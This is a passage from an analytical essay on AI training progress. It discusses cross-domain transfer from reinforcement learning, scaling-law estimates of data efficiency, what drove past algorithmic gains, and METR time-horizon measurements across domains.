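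Training on more prompts with checkable answers did not close the gap in conversation. An existing model trained on 46 times as many of these prompts as the mathematics-only model, drawn from many subjects, scored about the same on AlpacaEval (30.3% and 29.9%). The model trained on conversation scored 61.2%. A model rewarded for balancing millions of sets of accounts could therefore still explain them poorly to a company's directors.

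The transfer from conversation to mathematics is less surprising given that the conversation prompts covered several domains. Yin and colleagues also suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize correct reasoning, in which case knowledge of mathematics entered training through the reward model. The conversation tests have a similar weakness, because another AI model judged the replies and may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward model.

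Training on just 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and programming, while conversational ability kept improving with more prompts. A thousand prompts are hardly enough to teach either subject, so the gains must have come largely from knowledge acquired in pretraining.

### From office work to software

The models in these experiments are small, and most of the tasks require a single answer. Surge AI, which sells training data, tested transfer on longer tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). It trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents, files and web browsers, none of which were software engineering tasks. The model was trained first to imitate successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then with RL.

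The model's success rate on 40 similar office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, it rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, about 42 more of the 731 tasks. A gain that large is unlikely to come from which tasks happened to be chosen. On a test of command-line work, it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a gain of only two or three tasks that could easily be chance.

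Training also changed how the model worked. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts at the software tasks, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. In two examples, the trained model also took better account of what it had found. In an office task, the original model calculated a conversion rate by dividing clicks by store visits and got a result above 100%, while the trained model divided visits by clicks. In a software task, both models found the project's existing code for filtering data, but only the trained model used it, and the original wrote its own version.

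The result is encouraging for Greenblatt's view, but part of the transfer may have come from the teacher, Kimi K2.6. It had presumably seen a lot of software engineering, so the student could have picked up programming habits by imitating its attempts at office tasks. The office tasks also included command-line work. Mehta and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and did not separate the effects of imitation and RL.

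Reports conflict on whether training agents in one domain improves their performance in others. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that large-scale RL on programming tasks also improved other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning. But in preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents' scores in unfamiliar environments fell as their scores in the training environments rose. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 programming tasks and a varied set of environments, which may have kept its model from adapting too closely to any one of them. RL can also slightly lower scores on reasoning tasks. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), a model's score on a test of assigning people to teams fell from 25.70% to 23.46% after ordinary RL.

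The choice of training domain may account for some of these differences. When a model takes a small training step on domain A, its error in domain B changes by approximately

Δ*L*_B ≈ −*η* *g*_A · *g*_B

where *η* is the size of the step and *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients, the directions in which changing the weights would increase the error in each domain fastest. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on A also helps B. If they are at right angles, it has almost no effect, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm.

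*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses gradient geometry to choose what a model trains on next. It found that transfer varied sharply with the source domain, and that training in a domain where a model learns quickly may do little to improve its performance in others. Cheap data therefore does not always transfer best. Mathematics and programming, where data is cheapest, do seem to transfer fairly well to each other, but this is little evidence of whether either improves performance in hospital care.

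### Benchmarks that rise together

Epoch AI found in 2025 that a model that does well on a benchmark in one domain usually does well in others, and that a single factor, which amounts to general capability, accounts for much of the difference between models. When its researchers removed that factor, the clearest remaining pattern, which they nicknamed "Claudiness", was that Anthropic's Claude models were better than their general capability would predict at long tasks with software tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

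Strong transfer between domains would produce a strong common factor in scores, but one could also appear with no transfer at all. If a developer doubled its data for programming, law and medicine every year, scores in all three would rise together even if programming data did not improve law scores. Larger pretraining runs have a similar effect because they add text on thousands of subjects at once. Companies with more money can also afford more data in every domain, so scores would be correlated even among models released on the same day.

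Claude's distinctive profile suggests that a developer's choices about data and research still matter, because there would be no reason for such a profile if all training helped all domains equally. The profile doesn't show which choice was responsible, and it didn't last. Claude was relatively weak in advanced mathematics in 2025, but by November 2026 it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

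A better test would be to follow one developer as it added a lot of data in one domain and little in others. Outsiders rarely know when a developer has done this.

### What people who train models report

In September 2026, three researchers who train models discussed the question with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thought that RL already generalizes in practice. If it failed to, he said, models would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a stubborn gap would remain between those and real work. He considered this unlikely.

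John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more cautious. He said each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Progress in research and engineering then depends on the model's weakest areas, such as judgement or checking its own work.

Schulman thinks that transfer has driven much of AI's progress. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary and abridged translation of the conversation, he said that the field relies heavily on generalization but finds it hard to predict. One of his examples was that gains on tasks a program can check spread to tasks that are harder to check, which nobody had strong reason to expect. He also saw a drawback in that models' stories keep repeating the same themes and character names after RL.

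Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, said that RL changes a model's weights very little, which helps preserve the model's other abilities but limits how much new knowledge RL can add. His explanation fits the experiments of Huan and colleagues, in which RL did less damage than imitation but barely improved the medical score.

Millidge added that much of what people credit to RL happens earlier. He estimates that a model gets about 80% of the way to its final performance during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which developers now add a lot of synthetic reasoning. This makes apparent transfer harder to interpret. If a model improves at law after RL on mathematics, it may be drawing on legal reasoning that the developer added during mid-training.

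The views of all three deserve weight because they have seen many more training runs than any outsider. But developers rarely train the same large model with and without a whole domain of data, so even insiders mostly infer transfer from models whose data changed in several ways at once.

### Facts, methods and judgement

Some of these disagreements shrink once people specify what is supposed to transfer. To prepare a company's accounts, a model needs facts, such as current tax rates; methods, such as reconciling the ledger with the bank statement before going further; and judgement, such as deciding whether a finance director's explanation of an odd payment is believable.

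Facts transfer least between domains. A model can't learn this year's tax rates by practicing proofs, so if the rates are missing from its training data, someone has to add them or let the model look them up.

The evidence of transfer is strongest for methods. In a second Surge study, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved on all six outside programming tests, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Before this training, the model's typical failed attempt on one of those tests already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. In one failed attempt, it wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 checks failed.

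Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned how to finish a job. In one test, the trained model had to write a program to unpack compressed files, with no standard tool to check it against. It first wrote a program to compress files, so that it could compress some data, unpack it and see whether the original came back. Its training had included no such task. However, the study shows transfer only within programming, and the examples come from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so they show it at its best.

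Other methods transfer less. The models trained on mathematics could hardly solve a Zebra Puzzle, which requires working through clues and eliminating possibilities, even though that method seems as general as checking one's work. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that today's leading models are still poor at combining familiar steps to solve an unfamiliar problem, and that until models improve at this, each new domain will need its own training data. They propose using the software around the model to break a new task into pieces that each look familiar. If this works widely, developers could get more transfer from the same model.

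There is much less evidence on whether training in one domain improves judgement in others. The conversation tests come closest to measuring this, because they reward replies that seem helpful as well as correct, and training on mathematics produced only part of the gain on them. But they don't test whether a model can tell an honest explanation from a dishonest one. In accounting, training from other domains therefore probably helps most with the work that was already easiest to check.

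### The dispute over mathematics and cybersecurity

Greenblatt attributes AI's progress in mathematics and cybersecurity to transfer from training in other domains, because Anthropic seems to employ few expert labellers in either subject. Depue attributes the same progress to focused data collection, which he takes to include text for mid-training and custom RL tasks and environments.

They could both be right about the facts. A developer can collect a great deal of data in mathematics and cybersecurity without paying many experts to label it. For mathematics, it can gather problems with known answers. For cybersecurity, it can take old versions of programs with published flaws, ask a model to break in, and have a program check whether the attack worked. So Greenblatt's observation counts against the claim that progress requires large numbers of experts, but not against the claim that it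 requires data from the domain.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how many experts a developer uses. Suppliers recruit the experts on short contracts and may not tell them which company's model they are training, as Katya found at Mercor. A few excellent mathematicians might write a small but valuable set of problems without outsiders noticing.

Depue's reading also has gaps. OpenAI's olympiad team relied on general-purpose RL, which seems to fit Greenblatt's account better. OpenAI's lead in mathematics was not secure by the autumn of 2026, given the work of Anthropic's models on Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have collected mathematical data quickly, or its models may have benefited from practice at programming, since a Lean proof is a program.

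Both subjects are unusually well suited to transfer because they are close to programming, their results are often easy to check, and the web contains textbooks, worked problems and detailed reports of security flaws. Cheng and colleagues would predict strong transfer under those conditions. Even if Greenblatt is right about both subjects, a model might not be able to learn to run a hospital ward in the same way.

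### Separating transfer from hidden coverage

To measure how much a model carries over from one domain to another, researchers would have to control for what it already knows. They could invent a domain, such as the accounting rules of an imaginary country, and include the rules with each task so that the test measures how well the model applies them. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports a small step in this direction, in which models trained by RL on altered versions of simple games showed some improvement in domains absent from that training.

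A fuller experiment would train one copy of a base model on mathematics and programming, a second on the invented accounts, and a third only on giving answers in the required form. Subtracting the third copy's score from each of the other two would remove the gain from learning the answer format, which probably inflated the planning result in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. *T* would then measure how much of the benefit of direct practice came from training in another domain.

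The researchers would repeat this with base models that had seen no writing about the invented rules, a few hundred pages of it, or a whole library. If *T* stayed high with no pages, the model would have carried over a general skill. If *T* was high only with the library, RL would mostly have drawn out what the base model had already learned, as Cheng and colleagues suspect. The verifier would have to be a simple program, since a reward model could add knowledge of its own.

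AI companies could run a cheaper version of this experiment on real subjects. Anthropic, for instance, could leave every cybersecurity task out of one RL run, keep the computing power the same and compare the result with its usual model. The comparison would show how much those tasks contributed, but not how much the model had already learned about security in pretraining. Removing the subject from pretraining would be far harder, because ordinary discussions of programming often include advice about passwords, permissions and bugs.

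## Whether better learning methods can replace missing data

Even if little skill transfers between domains, a better learning method could help in all of them by letting the model learn more from each example. It would help a great deal with work such as unusual tax returns, where perhaps a few hundred cases exist and today's methods need many thousands. It would help much less where nobody has recorded a case, or where no case has occurred yet.

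### How much less data people need

Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for better methods on a comparison with people. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a millionfold difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are about 165,000 times his estimate for a person.

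Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and even counting the 16 years of physical experience before that as training, he puts the gap between people and AI at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers had supervised seven billion miles of driving by the end of 2025, which at 30 miles an hour would take about 230 million hours. That is 2,500 times the teenager's total, which fits his estimate. At the same speed, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come to only about 100 times the teenager's total, though its software has also driven billions of miles in simulation. Neither company's mileage shows how much data its software needed, because both kept recording long after their cars could drive.

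One objection is that people start with the results of evolution, while a model starts from arbitrary weights. Patel replies that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to hold anything like a trained network, whose weights fill terabytes. (The genome would actually fit in 750 megabytes, since it has about three billion letters of four kinds.) He thinks evolution supplied something closer to a learning method: the goals towards which the brain adjusts itself, and the settings that control how it does so. His argument is convincing about stored knowledge, but it also means that the figure of 200 million words excludes the search by which evolution found the method. Human learners prove that a far more efficient method exists, but not that AI researchers will find one soon.

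People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this input would raise a childhood's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap with DeepSeek's model to a factor of a few hundred to a few thousand. He discounts this input because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of it. But blind people still hear and touch things, and deaf people still see. Their example shows that no single sense is essential, but not that the senses together teach us little.

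Patel's better argument compares how people and models learn new skills once they already know a lot. An educated adult can pick up a new programming language without hundreds of teachers, but developers need hundreds of experts to teach a new skill to a model already trained on most of the web.

However, this comparison depends on how the model learns. Forethought considers learning from material in the prompt, called in-context learning, far more sample-efficient than training. Google tested in-context learning in 2024 on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. With a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Other researchers later found that most of the benefit came from the book's example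 sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. The model also loses the skill when the conversation ends, while a new employee remembers what she learned the day before.

### What a larger model could save

Perhaps models are simply too small. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts leading models at roughly five trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from the same text, so a model as large as a brain might need no more of it than a person does. Patel rejects this idea with a calculation from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Google DeepMind published in 2022:

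*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text.

On a fixed computing budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less text. The extra parameters lower their penalty by about α%, and the lost text raises the data penalty by about β%. At the best split of the budget, these two effects cancel:

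α*A*/*N*ᵅ = β*B*/*D*ᵝ

The parameter penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*ᵝ. An infinitely large model has no parameter penalty. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, *D*′, such that

*B*/*D*′ᵝ = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*ᵝ

and so

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

*A*, *B* and *E* have all dropped out, so the saving is the same whatever the size of the original model. It depends only on the two exponents, for which there are two sets of estimates. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The original fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early. It implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit gives about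 20, the ratio Google DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla itself.

| Constants | α | β | Reduction in data with infinite parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2022 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |

Patel's own figure is "~10", so his arithmetic is correct. If a developer had divided its budget optimally and used 33 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would still need about 4.6 trillion, roughly 23,000 times as many as a person hears and reads.

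Developers overtrain frontier models, giving them up to 100 times the recommended amount of text per parameter, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). With the corrected constants, a model overtrained 100-fold has a parameter penalty about 5.4 times its data penalty, and making it infinitely large would reduce the data it needs about 160-fold. A factor of 23 comes from undoing the overtraining, and the remaining factor of 7.1 comes from increasing the model's size further. Even a 160-fold saving would leave DeepSeek's model needing about 1,000 times as many words as a person.

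The formula is least reliable for models trained on very little text per parameter, which is where this argument uses it, and a different formula could give a different saving. In the chart that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, some of these runs ended with losses up to 70% higher than others that used similar amounts of computation, and the corrected fit leaves out the five most extreme. The argument extrapolates far beyond even those runs, to an infinitely large model. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative formula in which the two penalties interact instead of adding up. On one collection of training runs, it predicted the results of larger models with about a third of the original formula's error, although the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions.

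The constants also describe only one family of networks that learn in one way. With the corrected exponent, a method that halved *B* would cut the data needed about 6.7-fold, nearly as much as making the network infinitely large, and the formula doesn't limit how far a new method could lower *B* or raise β. In Patel's conversation with three researchers, Charlie O'Neill said his question is how far the Transformer and RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Scaling laws for today's networks can't measure that gap. Patel's calculation is a good argument against relying on size, but it doesn't show how much better methods could help.

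### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be close to Patel's count of the words in a childhood. With the usual methods, overfitting made a network with 1.4 billion parameters perform worse than one with 600 million. The scaling formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that more parameters always help. The much stronger penalty on large weights fixed the overfitting problem.

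They then tried ensembles, training several networks separately, each with its own random starting weights and order of text, and averaging their predictions. One theory of why this helps is that the same text contains several clues to the right answer, and a single network tends to settle on one of them, but which one varies between networks.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Equivalent number of equally likely next tokens |
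|---|---|---|
| Usual methods | 3.75 | 43 |
| Strong penalty on large weights, infinite size | 3.43 | 31 |
| The same, with infinitely many networks | 3.17 | 24 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 3.75 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely tokens.

By this measure, the full method was 5.17 times as data-efficient as the usual one. That figure comes from extending curves to infinity, but five networks that Kim and colleagues actually trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, were 3.75 times as efficient. The researchers expect the advantage to persist with more text, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of what DeepSeek used.

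An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to run as one, so the team had it write new text and trained a single small network on a mixture of that text and the original. The small network kept 83% of the benefit. More surprisingly, a network trained on the original text and the output of a single teacher of its own size did better than the teacher. The teacher's output can't contain information about the world that was missing from the original 200 million tokens, so the student must have extracted more from them.

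The largest gain came in a test on mathematics. Kim and colleagues took a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters and continued its training on four billion tokens of mathematical web text. With the settings that earlier researchers had used, the model averaged 30.6% on three tests. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data raised the average to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%. Training on all 73 billion tokens with the earlier settings gave 39.2%, so they report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But slightly more than half of the improvement came from better settings for a single model, so the gain would probably have been smaller if they had tuned the 73-billion-token run as carefully.

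Repetition has limits in practice too. Patel and Han cite 2026 evidence that filtering text so strictly that the model must train on the remainder dozens of times gives worse results than using a larger, lower-quality collection.

Rewriting training text seems to work better than repeating it. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on how open developers train their models, lists a technique in which a language model rephrases factual and mathematical text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K2 in 2025. In Moonshot's own comparison, a model trained once on each of ten rewordings of every text answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the originals.

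In 2024, Stanford researchers started with 265 articles and stories totaling only 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in these texts related to one another, then trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the result. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the originals alone lowered its score slightly. This is a useful form of learning from little data, since a company could do the same with its own manuals. But the method relied on GPT-4's broad general knowledge and still needed original texts to work from.

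A model can also adjust its weights while in use. Researchers at MIT tested a model with eight billion parameters on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, giving it ten worked examples of each. It averaged 50.5% with the examples in its prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained briefly on them before answering. The gain was modest, and the researchers made a separate, temporary adjustment for each task. Keeping thousands of such adjustments without damaging older skills is harder. Beren Millidge told Patel that if AI had not transformed the world by 2036, his default explanation would be that continual learning had proved extremely hard and that skill at learning had failed to generalize.

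Together, these experiments suggest that a model could learn perhaps two to ten times as much from the same text. That is enough to postpone a text shortage by several years, but it would close only a small part of the gap between models and human learners.

### What drove past gains

If learning methods had been improving very quickly for years, that would be a reason to expect more. Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less computing power developers need to reach the same result. To compare models that never took the same tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that each score depends on the gap between a model's capability *c* and a benchmark's difficulty *d*:

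score = σ(*k*(*c* − *d*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and *k* sets its steepness. They fitted this to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Combined with estimates of training compute, the resulting scale implies that developers need about six times less computing power each year for the same capability, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

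That figure combines better methods with better data, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better filtering of training data as software progress, along with changes to the network. It also doesn't measure sample efficiency. A developer who needs six times less computing power will use about 2.4 times less text (the square root of six) if the ratio of text to parameters stays the same, but may use no less text at all if the saving comes from shrinking the network.

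In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT try to account for an older estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small networks to measure how much worse they became, compared designs at several sizes, and extended the trends to 2023 computing budgets.

| Change, 2012 to 2023 | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
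| The Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design | 352-fold |
| Developers used more text per parameter | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller changes to networks and training | 2.6-fold |
| Unexplained | 6.5-fold |
| Total | About 22,000-fold |

The second row shows that data and algorithms are hard to separate. Researchers count the change as algorithmic because it came from a better formula for dividing a computing budget. But following the formula meant training smaller networks on more text, which developers could do only because the web had plenty.

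Gundlach and colleagues name data selection as one possible source of the unexplained remainder, though they ran no experiments on data. Even if it were the only source, better data would account for just under a fifth of the total gain, measured in doublings. Including the extra text per parameter would raise that share to about a third. These results are extrapolated a long way, since the largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters.

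Patel and Han found nearly the reverse in their experiments with small models. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in the combined gain. Much of the disagreement comes from the periods compared, because theirs starts in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard. Without the Transformer, about 62-fold of the MIT total remains, and the extra text and the unexplained part could make up 24-fold of that. On that reading, the Transformer dominated the decade's gains, and data has mattered more since.

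Patel and Han's two gains together come to 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, well below Epoch AI's sixfold. Some of the difference must come from changes that only help in large training runs. Patel and Han suggest that better models helped mainly by preventing crashes and instability, which made very large runs possible, and less by saving computing power. Much of the rest probably comes from RL and other training after pretraining, which their experiment left out.

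Anthropic's experience is similar. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, can see training runs that outsiders can't. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this count includes RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's most telling example, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

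These figures are strong evidence that progress did not come mainly from bigger training runs, but they are much weaker evidence about the role of data. The Sonnet models improved through RL, which requires both a method for learning from rollouts and environments in which to produce them. Anthropic could have gained those ten points from a better algorithm, better environments or both. Any of these gains would look algorithmic to someone who compared capability with computing power, so Kaplan's statement and Patel's are compatible.

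OpenAI's figures are similarly hard to explain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of the company's pretrained models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Public web text grows by only about 3% a year, so new web pages can't be the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Purchased or synthetic data could also have contributed. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model trained on more or better code would do well on that test even if it had become no better at learning.

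### Why open models catch up

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, would help open models catch up whether data or algorithms drove progress. Patel took their short lag as evidence for data, since rivals can copy a model's answers but not its training tricks. But those answers reflect everything that went into the model, including the training tricks. Suppose that one developer invented a learning method ten times as efficient as any other and used exactly the same data as its rivals. Its model would give better answers, and a rival that trained on them would close much of the gap without learning the method.

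Some published methods are valuable in themselves. The list that includes rephrased text also includes Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a model's weights, which the commenter credits with roughly doubling efficiency by itself. The commenter also describes a more than tenfold gain in efficiency between model families that used neither distillation nor synthetic data. But those families were trained on different text, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of methods either.

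Followers also have an easier task than leaders. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls between 16-fold and 60-fold each year, far faster than most estimates of progress at the frontier. A reader objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with far less just by being less wasteful. If the objection is right, the rate is weak evidence about methods in general, but it helps explain why the lag behind leaders can be short.

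A fairer test would have an open developer train two copies of a model, one with answers from the leading closed models and one without. If the second copy fell far behind, it would mean that followers depend on the leaders' data, regardless of what made the leaders good.

### When there is nothing to learn from

Every method in these experiments needed some text to start with. Gemini could translate almost no Kalamang until it had the grammar book. Ensembles and rewriting get more out of existing records, but they can't reveal what a customer decided in a meeting if nobody wrote it down.

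Better methods would still shorten the gap. Suppose a government introduces a new tax relief. A very efficient learner could handle the clear cases after reading the law once. Neither it nor a human adviser could know how inspectors will treat borderline claims until they have judged some. But once ten rulings exist, the learner might get as much from them as today's models would from ten thousand. For a common kind of claim, that could cut the delay from many years to months.

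Some questions take a great deal of data to answer, however good the learner is, because chance affects the outcomes. This is why a developer would need 10,000 acquisitions of each kind to detect slightly better advice, and the number does not depend on how a neural network learns. A good learner can use more than the bare result, for example by studying why each deal failed. Experienced advisers do this and still disagree about which advice works. People are not the highly efficient learners of Patel's comparison in such work, so a model that matched them would be just as uncertain.

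## Whether measured progress follows the supply of data

If the supply of data determines how fast AI improves, models should be gaining on people much faster in software than in driving or housework. Testing this requires a measure that is comparable across domains. Percentage scores aren't, because 20% on a hard test may take more skill than 70% on an easy one. The closest is the time horizon, which METR developed for software and later applied to other work.

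### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no successful attempt to go by, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026) models the chance of success as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

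Here *t* is the length of the task for a human, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length

*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, that is only about 70 minutes. The same model would still have a 40% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours.

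The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its human testers know as little about each project as a new employee would. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do what someone who knows the project well gets done in a day.

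The exact number also depends on the fitted curve. In March 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours because a steeper curve fitted best. Estimated growth rates vary less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the human completion times shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

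### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the formula to nine existing benchmarks in July 2025. For the many benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed a typical β and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. It also often had to estimate how long the tasks take humans. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself and got 24 out of 28 right.

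Horizons for science questions, mathematics competitions and software ranged from about 50 minutes to more than 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Inaccurate clicking may partly explain the shorter horizons. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place.

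For driving, METR used reports of how far Tesla's self-driving software travelled between disengagements, when the driver takes over. If a failure is equally likely at every moment and one occurs every *k* minutes on average, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without a failure is e^(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to one half at

*t* = *k* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69*k*

This horizon doubled about every 20 months. The figure covers only Tesla, and METR thought that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead.

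METR found no domain in which time horizons were clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. But it had to leave out video, because a time horizon means little where longer tasks aren't much harder, and long videos were hardly more difficult for models than short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

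### What different growth rates add up to

Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 512 (2⁹), while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of about 3.5 (2¹·⁸). If two domains began with the same horizon, one would end up with a horizon nearly 150 times as long as the other's.

A difference in level has a much milder effect than a difference in growth rate, because the lag stays constant instead of growing every year. If computer use starts at one-fiftieth of software's level and both double every 4 months, computer use needs log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, to reach the level where software began. It stays that far behind as long as the rates match. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind.

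However, doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's software tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of computer use, some of the rapid growth in its horizon may have come from passing through this easier range, since it stood at around two minutes in early 2025.

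### Software in late 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a test set with more long tasks, estimated in January 2026 that the software horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The same month, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

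By then the measurements were becoming very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had measured human times for five of them. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

In November, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of Cotra's January range. In mathematics, the proofs of autumn 2026 are so far beyond competition problems that the 2025 tests can no longer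 measure progress.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new METR tasks on which models remain weak. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks depend on judgement that no program can score, so the results are what one would expect from Jason Wei's claim about verification.

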